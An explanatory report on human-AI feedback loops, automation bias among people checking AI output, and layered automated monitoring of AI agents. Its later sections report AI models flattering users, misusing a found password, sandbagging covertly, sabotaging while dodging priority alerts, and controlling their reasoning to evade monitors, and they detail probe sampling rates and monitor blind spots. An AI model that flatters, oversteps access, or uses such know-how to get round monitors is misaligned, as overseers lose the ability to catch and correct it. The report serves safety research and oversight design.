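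The bias did not grow significantly when other participants took the network's place. The final group answered "more sad" 51.5% of the time, compared with a baseline of 50.6%. People changed their answers in 33% of disagreements with the network but only 11% of disagreements with a person. Believing that the advice came from an AI contributed to the network's greater influence, since the bias grew less when participants thought the network was a person.

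Participants also misjudged how much a system had influenced them. In an experiment on estimating the movement of dots, a biased algorithm made their estimates more biased and an accurate one made them more accurate. The two effects were equally large, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. Asking overseers whether a system sways them is therefore not a reliable check.

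Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. After seeing these pictures for 1.5 seconds at a time, participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

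This is strong evidence that bias can pass from people to a system and on to other people. But Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the final group's answers, so they did not observe repeated rounds of the loop. They also did not test how long the bias lasts. If it does last, it could mislead a benefits office that records an error by its risk score each time a caseworker overrides the score. Caseworkers who had absorbed the score's bias would override it less often, so the recorded error rate would fall.

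### Chatbots and user approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more *sycophantic*: too ready to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI trains such models partly by rating their answers and making the kinds that rate highly more likely. The update added ratings based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

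OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said that this decision was wrong.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Effective intervention therefore took two to four days, in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

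The user test could not have been an independent check, because both it and the new training signal relied largely on what users liked. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before release, and to block releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which did not say in either how much the clicks contributed compared with the other changes in the update.

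Other evidence also suggests that approval is a poor measure of whether an answer helps. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of preference data from Anthropic, in which matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, which found that sycophantic answers made people less willing to repair conflicts with others but increased their trust in the AI and their preference for it. Harmful behaviour can therefore raise ratings.

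A loop can also develop within a single long conversation, as the user and the chatbot respond to each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. A statistical model in which the person and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the person was the main driver. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined another set of logs and found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. Both are observational studies of people who already had problems, so they can't show how common such problems are.

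Warning users about sycophancy may not be enough to protect them from it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who updated their beliefs with perfect rationality. Users who suspected that the chatbot was sycophantic became convinced of something false much less often than those who did not, but some still did. Real people might do better or worse. A monitor that reads one message at a time could also miss a delusional spiral, since each message might be only mildly flattering. *DelusionEval* (2026) therefore examines conversations over many turns, and finds that current chatbots still show behaviours typical of these spirals.

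### Agents that reuse their own mistakes

Agents that keep a memory can form a feedback loop without any user involvement. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an agent's decisions determine what it stores, which in turn shapes its later decisions. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) measured this effect in an agent that graded its own answers and stored them for reuse. The agent got 32% of questions wrong when none of the memories it retrieved were wrong answers marked as correct, and 61% wrong when all of them were. The pattern held for both easy and hard questions, so difficulty alone does not explain it.

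The agent graded its own answers leniently, accepting 90% of the right ones and 76% of the wrong ones, and 42% of the memories it had marked as correct were wrong. These figures imply that its grades would hardly have revealed the problem. With only correct memories, it would be right 68% of the time and mark about 86% of its answers as correct. With 42% of its trusted memories wrong, it would be right only about 52% of the time but still mark about 83% as correct. In this experiment, the share of wrong memories levelled off.

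*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can infer a faulty rule from an error, act on it, and store the results as new memories. Deleting the original error may therefore not be enough to fix the agent. Anyone correcting it would also have to find the later memories that came from that error.

### How to find a loop

Rao and colleagues list human-AI feedback loops among things that are hard to monitor. The most direct way to find one is to keep a *comparison group* of cases that people deliberately decide without the system. If the bank set some interest rates without the model, 10% of those borrowers would default, compared with 20% of the others. With about 200 borrowers in each group, the bank would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a difference between 10% and 12%, it would need about 3,800 in each.

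Keeping a comparison group means deliberately treating similar people differently. If the system helps, the comparison group misses out, and if it does harm, everyone else suffers while the evidence comes in. This is easiest to justify when nobody yet knows which group is better off, and when the organisation agrees in advance to stop the comparison once the answer is clear.

The system can also influence decisions in the comparison group. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people's judgement shifted even before they saw the network's answer, so a caseworker who uses a risk score in the morning may carry its bias into cases they decide without it in the afternoon. One solution is to assign whole offices or doctors to work with or without the system. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving randomly selected caregivers access to a model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those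 of the other caregivers' patients. Such trials usually need more patients than trials that randomise individual patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier, but the effect of a new drug introduced in the same month could hide the model's effect or be mistaken for it.

Organisations can also use *randomised exposure*, in which chance determines who encounters a system's output or what happens in a small share of cases. A police department could assign 5% of patrols by coin toss, so that each of two neighbourhoods always got at least 2.5%. It could then weight each recorded crime to correct for unequal patrols. But a crime found in a neighbourhood with 2.5% of patrols would count 40 times (1 ÷ 0.025), so a few chance discoveries could distort the estimate.

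In lending, randomisation would mean approving a random selection of applicants whom the model would refuse, to find out whether they repay. Some would default and end up with debts and a damaged credit record. A benefits agency that investigated random low-risk claimants would learn what fraud its score misses, but it would also put innocent people through an investigation.

Randomisation also fails if the organisation measures the wrong outcome. A test that randomly gives some users a new chatbot can show which version they like, but not whether the new version is good for them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) instead describes an experiment in which people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Random examples included numbers that broke their expectations, while a sycophantic AI chose examples that fitted their guesses. The AI's examples were all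 valid, so a monitor that checked only facts would have found nothing wrong.

This is why it helps to measure outcomes outside the system. A police department can survey residents about crimes they never reported, a hospital can track patient survival as well as its model's AUC, and a chatbot company can ask users months later how they are doing. Surveys are slow and expensive, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Tracking borrowers or patients across institutions also requires sharing sensitive data. Even good outside data show only that outcomes have changed, so a bank would still need a comparison group to distinguish its own effect on borrowers from that of a recession.

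*Records of the system's influence* make these methods more reliable. A bank can record which version of the model scored each applicant, what the loan officer saw, and what the officer decided. It can then avoid treating defaults that its own interest rates helped cause as independent evidence that the model was right. For an agent, a log of which memories it used when writing new ones would help trace the effects of an error. For caseworkers, the most useful record is their judgement before they see the score, but recording it adds work to every case and lets managers monitor staff more closely. Keeping detailed personal data for years also creates a privacy risk. If the bank always follows the model, even perfect records can't show what would have happened without it.

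## Experiments on people who check AI output

In an experiment, researchers can use cases whose answers they know, decide when the AI will be wrong, and count the errors that people let through. In real workplaces, they can rarely count these errors because the true outcome becomes known late or never. Most experiments so far involve decision systems that make one recommendation at a time.

### Why a person and an AI can do worse than the AI alone

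*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

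The outcome depended mostly on who was better at the task. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One team in the meta-analysis used the same design on several tasks, with AI that was equally accurate on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

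An overseer can correct an AI's mistakes or introduce new ones. Out of 100 birds, the AI got 27 wrong, and people must have corrected at least 17 of those to reach 90 right answers. With the hotel reviews, they must have replaced at least 4 of the AI's 73 right answers with wrong ones, and more if they also corrected some of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

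If d is the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person corrects, and f is the share of its right answers that the person spoils, the person improves on the AI only when

AI's accuracy < d ÷ (d + f)

Suppose someone corrects 70% of an AI's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. Their checking improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 93% of the time. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, checking raises accuracy to 87.5%. With one that is right 99% of the time, it lowers accuracy to about 95%, because there are few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil.

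When the AI is 99% accurate, this person introduces about seven errors for each one they correct. Their checking could still do more good than harm if the corrected errors are missed cancers and the new ones are unnecessary follow-up scans.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern with newer systems. It covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

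In the 2024 meta-analysis, about 98% of the variation between results came from real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen in a particular hospital or benefits office.

### Radiologists and physicians given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard classification for breast imaging findings. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

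The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from a release by the journal's publisher, RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The last column is calculated from the results using the formula above.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Would improve an AI with accuracy below |
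|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

The last column is based on the assumptions that radiologists would behave the same way with a more accurate system and that every wrong category is equally serious. It is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that even very experienced radiologists would struggle to improve on a good system's overall accuracy.

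The experiment compared radiologists' readings after right and wrong suggestions, but didn't compare either with unaided readings. Some radiologists might have misjudged the same images without any suggestion, so automation bias may not explain the whole drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice presented as coming from an AI, not how they work with a real product.

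AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a smaller experiment from the University of Nottingham, published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers examined mammograms unaided and then again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the tool missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked slightly less closely at these images.

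When the tool marked something harmless, however, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases, up from 21% when they worked alone. A likely reason is that a wrong mark gives the reader a specific spot to check and dismiss, while a missed cancer has no mark to prompt a check. The 60 test cases included 40 cancers, 14 of which the tool had missed, so the results don't show whether it would help or harm in routine use.

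False alarms from AI can mislead less experienced people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without AI. Each of these figures comes from only 30 readings.

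Physicians can be misled by a chatbot too, even when they are free to ignore it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group got sound recommendations for all six cases, while the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the other group's recommendations.

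Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed-advice group also received three sound recommendations, so its average may understate the harm in the cases with errors. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial did not test whether flawed advice is worse than none.

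### Overseers and discriminatory recommendations

A person might miss a tumour but still notice that a system is treating women unfairly. In the European Commission Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 other people add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay money lent to them. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people as "applicants" and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

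About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women instead. The generic AI also made them more likely to discriminate against Italian applicants.

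The AI had this effect even though participants mostly ignored it. When it rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they still chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. A small influence in the same direction on every decision was enough to change who got the jobs and loans overall.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion (a reluctance to follow an algorithm) rather than automation bias, and overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Their data only partly support this. Participants' own preferences affected their choices just as much without an AI, so the fair AI did not make them more biased. A simpler reading is that people gave the AI's grade a little weight, whichever AI they had, and otherwise kept their own biases.

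In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An employer that wants overseers to correct discrimination would therefore have to explicitly tell them to do so.

### How far the results agree

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants, about a third of them in healthcare. The medical results were mostly consistent. In one study of 30 physicians reading heart traces, wrong automated diagnoses reduced accuracy from about 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows and from 86% to 27% among the others. Romeo and Conti find broad agreement across the studies that professional experience is the most important protection, though experts also make more errors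 when the AI is wrong.

Outside medicine the results are more mixed. Three of the studies found no evidence of automation bias. People in them tended to follow advice that fitted what they already believed, so the advice they rejected was not necessarily bad. In an experiment on employment decisions, for example, when the AI's scores were low, participants were more inclined to end the contracts of teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than those of Dutch teachers with similar scores.

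The review can't show how common automation bias is, because it included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance. The most common measure in these studies was how often people agreed with a wrong recommendation. This measure overstates the AI's influence whenever someone would have made the same mistake alone.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

After the mammography experiment, RSNA listed possible safeguards: showing users the system's confidence level, teaching them how it reaches its results, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The experimental support for these safeguards is weak.

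In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together, but the 2026 update found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. This doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors, because people who simply agree more with an accurate AI will also score better. In one mammography study that Romeo and Conti describe, heatmaps showing where the AI had found something improved radiologists' accuracy only when the AI was right, and tended to lead to over-diagnosis when it was wrong.

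Showing people evidence seems to work better than giving them an AI's verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for fact-checking AI-written text. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its explanation, confidence and verdict, but their trust better matched its reliability when it showed only search results and evidence. Without a verdict, people have to work out an answer themselves and are less tempted to check only whether the assistant's reasons sound plausible.

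**Confidence displays**, like explanations, made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. A more elaborate version did better in a randomised trial reported in 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

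The traffic light is a second monitor, so it will miss any mistakes that the other models share with ChatGPT. Those models were unlikely to make the planted errors, so the light may work less well in ordinary use than it did in the trial. The trial also tested the light and the benchmark figure together, so its results can't show which one helped.

**Warnings.** The EU's AI Act relies on something close to a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias but doesn't directly regulate the bias itself. Romeo and Conti describe a study of personnel selection in which people who learned that the AI might make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, which led to better decisions. Emphasising participants' responsibility had no significant effect on how much they checked.

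In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, people who were warned about a discriminatory AI followed it as often as others followed a fair one. The difference may be that a warning about errors gives people something to look for, while a discriminatory preference is hard to see in any single pair of applicants. People may also not notice when their attention slips. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, users could describe lapses in their oversight but often had not noticed them at the time.

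Among remedies that target the AI's errors, making people think before they accept its answer has the best evidence. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti summarise, some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Together, these designs led to less over-reliance on wrong recommendations than explanations or displays of uncertainty did. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with either approach. They preferred the designs that demanded less effort, so an organisation that chose its software by user satisfaction would probably choose a design that does less to prevent over-reliance.

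Judging first has drawbacks too. In a study of medical diagnosis in the same review, seeing the AI's answer first improved overall accuracy but also made people more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. Those who judged first sometimes stuck to their own answer when they should have changed it. When the AI agreed with them, they could also trust it too much later. In the earlier formula, judging first can raise both the share of the AI's errors that people correct and the share of its right answers that they replace with wrong ones. It therefore makes most sense where the AI is often wrong or its errors could do serious harm.

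Judging claims before seeing the AI's recommendation also takes much longer. Suppose a caseworker needs six minutes to judge a claim alone and two minutes to check a recommendation. Checking a day's 80 recommendations takes 2 hours 40 minutes, but judging all 80 claims first takes at least eight hours, which removes most of the time the AI was supposed to save. Rushing would undermine the remedy, since another study in the review found that people were more influenced by the AI when they had less time for their final decision. As a compromise, the caseworker could judge a random 10% of claims first, which would add about 48 minutes a day. This would show how often the AI changes the caseworker's mind, but it would protect only those eight claimants.

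**Training.** All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. Training in the subject being judged looks more promising. In a study of 210 nurses and physicians in Romeo and Conti's review, those with specific training in wound care were less likely to agree with wrong AI advice about wounds. Another study in the review found that people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it more often than those who knew very little or a lot. These two results are associations, and people who seek out training may differ in other ways.

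*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations deliberately put mistakes into AI advice to see whether staff notice. It argues that such drills should become standard practice but does not test whether they make people more vigilant. The physician trials, which used planted errors, show that the method can at least measure a problem.

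Measuring one person this way takes many drills. If a caseworker catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be from about 46% to 88% (a 95% confidence interval). Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as trusting AI advice when the person would have decided better alone, so missing a planted error doesn't prove over-reliance. To test for it, an organisation could show the same case to other staff without the advice and compare how many get it right. It would need to remove every planted error before anyone acted on it, since a fake risk score that reached the fraud team could cost a real claimant money.

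### Where people add value

These experiments don't support leaving every decision to the AI. Even in the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists chose the right category in nearly half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong, whereas an AI working alone would have got them all wrong.

People help most when they have information that the AI lacks. This is probably why they added so much in the bird task and so little in the hotel review task. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews believed that they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's particular situation. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't give them information about applicants' particular situations. A caseworker who can phone a claimant's former employer could learn something that the risk score leaves out, an advantage that most laboratory participants don't have.

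The type of task also seems to matter. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), though the true effect could easily be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can do. In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

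Splitting up the work may therefore be better than having a person check all of it. Only 3 of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average result was positive but far from conclusive (g = 0.22). In the 2026 update, some division of labour was associated with better results, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such comparisons don't establish cause. Jain and colleagues got better results by combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence than by relying on either alone. Such a system can direct people to the cases where they are most likely to be useful, but it will not help with errors that the AI makes confidently.

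### What changes outside the laboratory

Real overseers see far fewer errors than the people in these experiments. The AI was wrong in 12 of the 40 test mammograms and in half of the cases given to physicians who received flawed advice. If an AI errs once in 1,000 cases, someone who checks 50 cases a day would see about one error a month. People who expect errors are likely to look harder for them, so the laboratory detection rates may be too high for real work. Experiments that last an hour or two also can't show how people's checking changes after months of correct recommendations.

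The stakes were also low. The bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned about €4 to €6 on average, and nobody lost a job over their choices. A radiologist whose patient may die has more reason to be careful, but also has other patients waiting. It isn't clear whether the higher stakes or the time pressure has the stronger effect.

Most of the AI systems in these experiments were also weaker than today's. The 2024 meta-analysis covers studies only up to mid-2023, and the Pakistani trial used GPT-4o. If newer systems are better than people at more tasks, more workplaces will resemble the hotel-review task, where the AI outperformed people, than the bird task. Overseers should then have fewer errors to catch, but they may be worse at catching those that remain.

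Agents are harder to oversee than single recommendations because the overseer has to find which step went wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) therefore focuses on how people locate and define errors in an agent's work. *Looks Fine to Me* includes a controlled study with 36 people that separates visible failures from silent flaws, where the finished work looks fine but isn't. A radiologist in the mammography experiments had one image and one suggestion to compare. The programmer whose agent ran 200 commands would have needed over half an hour to read them at ten seconds each, and might still have mistaken the deletion for part of tidying up.

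## Automated monitors in tests and in use

Agents do too much for people to read it all, so AI developers leave most of this reading to other AI systems. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it monitors its most capable models. The account describes four layers of checks that a session can pass through.

### A session's path through the four layers

Suppose an agent in one of OpenAI's internal evaluations has to work out why a program runs slowly. It finds someone's password in a log file and uses it to open a database unrelated to the task.

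The first layer, which OpenAI calls Layer 0, consists of activation probes. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), they inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. If the activity around the password resembles a pattern the probes can detect, the session moves to the next layer. If it doesn't, the session may still move on as part of OpenAI's random 5% sample of unflagged traffic. OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, according to Diario TI. If the probes never reacted to misused passwords, the random sample would have about an even chance of including at least one of 14 such sessions, and a 95% chance of including at least one of 59 (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95).

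Traffic skips the probes and goes straight to Layer 1 if it comes from frontier reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training of the newest models) or from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity.

In Layer 1, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. In the example, it could find the command that opened the database and the agent's reasoning about whether the password would work. For Codex and frontier training, this review happens at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards reviewing this traffic at least every 30 minutes.

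A flagged session goes to an investigating agent in Layer 2. This agent can read the session's full history, look up the evaluation's purpose, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. It might find that the evaluation's designers deliberately left the password there and allowed agents to use it. OpenAI has separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigators look for incidents that need intervention, while the alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

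For sensitive work, including evaluations, Layer 3 compares the session with evidence from outside it, such as network logs and past incidents. The agent's record shows that it tried to open the database, and the network log could show whether it succeeded. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. Less sensitive work has no Layer 3, and the Layer 2 investigator can alert people directly.

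This order saves computing power. If the probes flagged 10% of traffic, for example, the reviewing model would read that 10% plus 5% of the rest, or 14.5% in total.

The investigator needs the full history because an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. Reading a password file, opening a connection and sending a message are all normal in some tasks, but together might amount to theft. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how failures of this kind led the company to pause internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI then added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

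To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. Someone judging the command by what it could have done might have rated it more serious. OpenAI gives no counts and cautions that the model might not repeat the same misbehaviour in a replay.

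Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use probes followed by a language model, according to *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), but to catch people who misuse a model. Anthropic's probes check both the user's input and the model's output for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, while DeepMind's check only the input, for cyberattacks. In DeepMind's tests, known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method. Neither company's paper covers the possibility that reinforcement learning could teach a model to evade the probes.

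### How much a model's reasoning reveals

OpenAI's reviewing model and investigators rely heavily on the chain of thought, so it matters how much the chain of thought reveals. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI researchers published in December 2025, evaluates this with three kinds of test, 13 in all, across 24 environments. In some tests, the researchers change one thing about a task, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In others, they ask the monitor how the model reached its answer. In the rest, they ask it whether the finished work has a particular property, such as containing code that cheats its tests.

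Monitors did better when they could read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and outputs. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not make monitoring much harder. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one and be easier to monitor, although it used more computing power.

In METR's early work on monitorability, an agent had to complete a side task alongside its assigned work without a monitor noticing the side task.

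OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, were worse. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay critical of OpenAI, quotes at length from Astra's system card, OpenAI's own report on its testing. OpenAI used three monitors, of which one read the reasoning, one read the actions and outputs, and one read everything, as OpenAI's monitors do in ordinary use. Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than that of earlier models, but monitoring its actions worked better than before. The OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak says that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions still work reliably.

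Astra also has more control than two earlier models over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI measures this by giving models instructions about their reasoning and checking whether the models follow them. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, but Astra did so 60.9% of the time. A model with this control could leave out whatever a monitor is looking for.

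In its sabotage tests, OpenAI gave Astra a coding task and a harmful side task and told it to do both without alerting the monitor. Monitors that could read its actions mostly caught it, but it was good at avoiding the highest-priority alerts, which were the most likely to bring a quick human response.

Monitoring a model's actions is less useful for detecting *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test, because a deliberate failure looks much like a genuine one. When researchers told Astra to sandbag covertly, it could do so undetected. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried this by itself, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests checking instead whether a model's results are consistent with each other. A model that fails easy problems while solving harder ones of the same type would be suspicious, whatever its reasoning contains.

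In the most reassuring test, Astra had to solve an unrelated maths problem during another task, and the monitor with full access detected this every time. OpenAI infers that Astra can't conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary text, so it could evade monitors only on tasks that don't require written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that written reasoning can help with a forbidden task without revealing it, just as a revolutionary whose notebook the police will read can still use it to write down train times. The monitor in this test was also looking specifically for maths, which made detection easier.

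The UK AI Security Institute tested how well Astra solves maths problems without writing out any reasoning. It estimated that Astra could solve problems that take a human about 30 minutes, while the essay's author would have expected 5 to 9 minutes from Astra's general ability. The institute had limited time, and it warned that the estimate may be too high because Astra might have seen the problems in training. It also could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, which would have been more relevant to monitoring.

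OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability to a jump in intelligence. Astra uses a small amount of *recurrent depth*, a technique that lets a model do more of its thinking before it writes anything, but OpenAI believes this has had little effect so far. In Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), the company acknowledges that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and says this was unintentional. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large to fit the earlier trend. It also cites a March OpenAI paper that found reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning, whereas Astra's control grew during training.

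If intelligence alone explains the decline, each new model will probably be harder to monitor than the last. But if something specific to Astra's training is responsible, OpenAI may be able to reverse the decline. The system card warns that a few more declines like this one would leave the company with much less confidence in its current monitors, while the essay argues that it should have lost much of that confidence already.

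### When reasoning misleads the monitor

Access to a model's reasoning can also make a monitor worse. METR reported that in one incident with Anthropic's model Mythos 5, a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions with access to the chain of thought and about 50% without it. Diario TI (2026) takes this to suggest that reasoning that justifies an action can mislead a monitor. An AI assistant's explanations similarly misled people in the fact-checking experiment in the previous section.

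This was a single incident, so it doesn't overturn the tests in which monitors did better when they could see the model's reasoning. Seeing the reasoning probably helps a monitor most when the reasoning openly describes the wrongdoing, and makes detection worse when the reasoning concludes that the action is fine. A developer could run one monitor with the reasoning and one without, and investigate if either raised a flag. In the Mythos 5 incident, this would have flagged about half of the actions. In ordinary use, however, the developer would have to deal with false alarms from both monitors.

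Developers can also make a model's reasoning less useful for monitoring by training on it. If a model earns a lower reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of giving it up. OpenAI has observed this in its own research. Therefore, when a training session triggers a monitor, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the session in the training data. Anthropic likewise reports that it does not train its models against the monitor it uses to find reward hacking.

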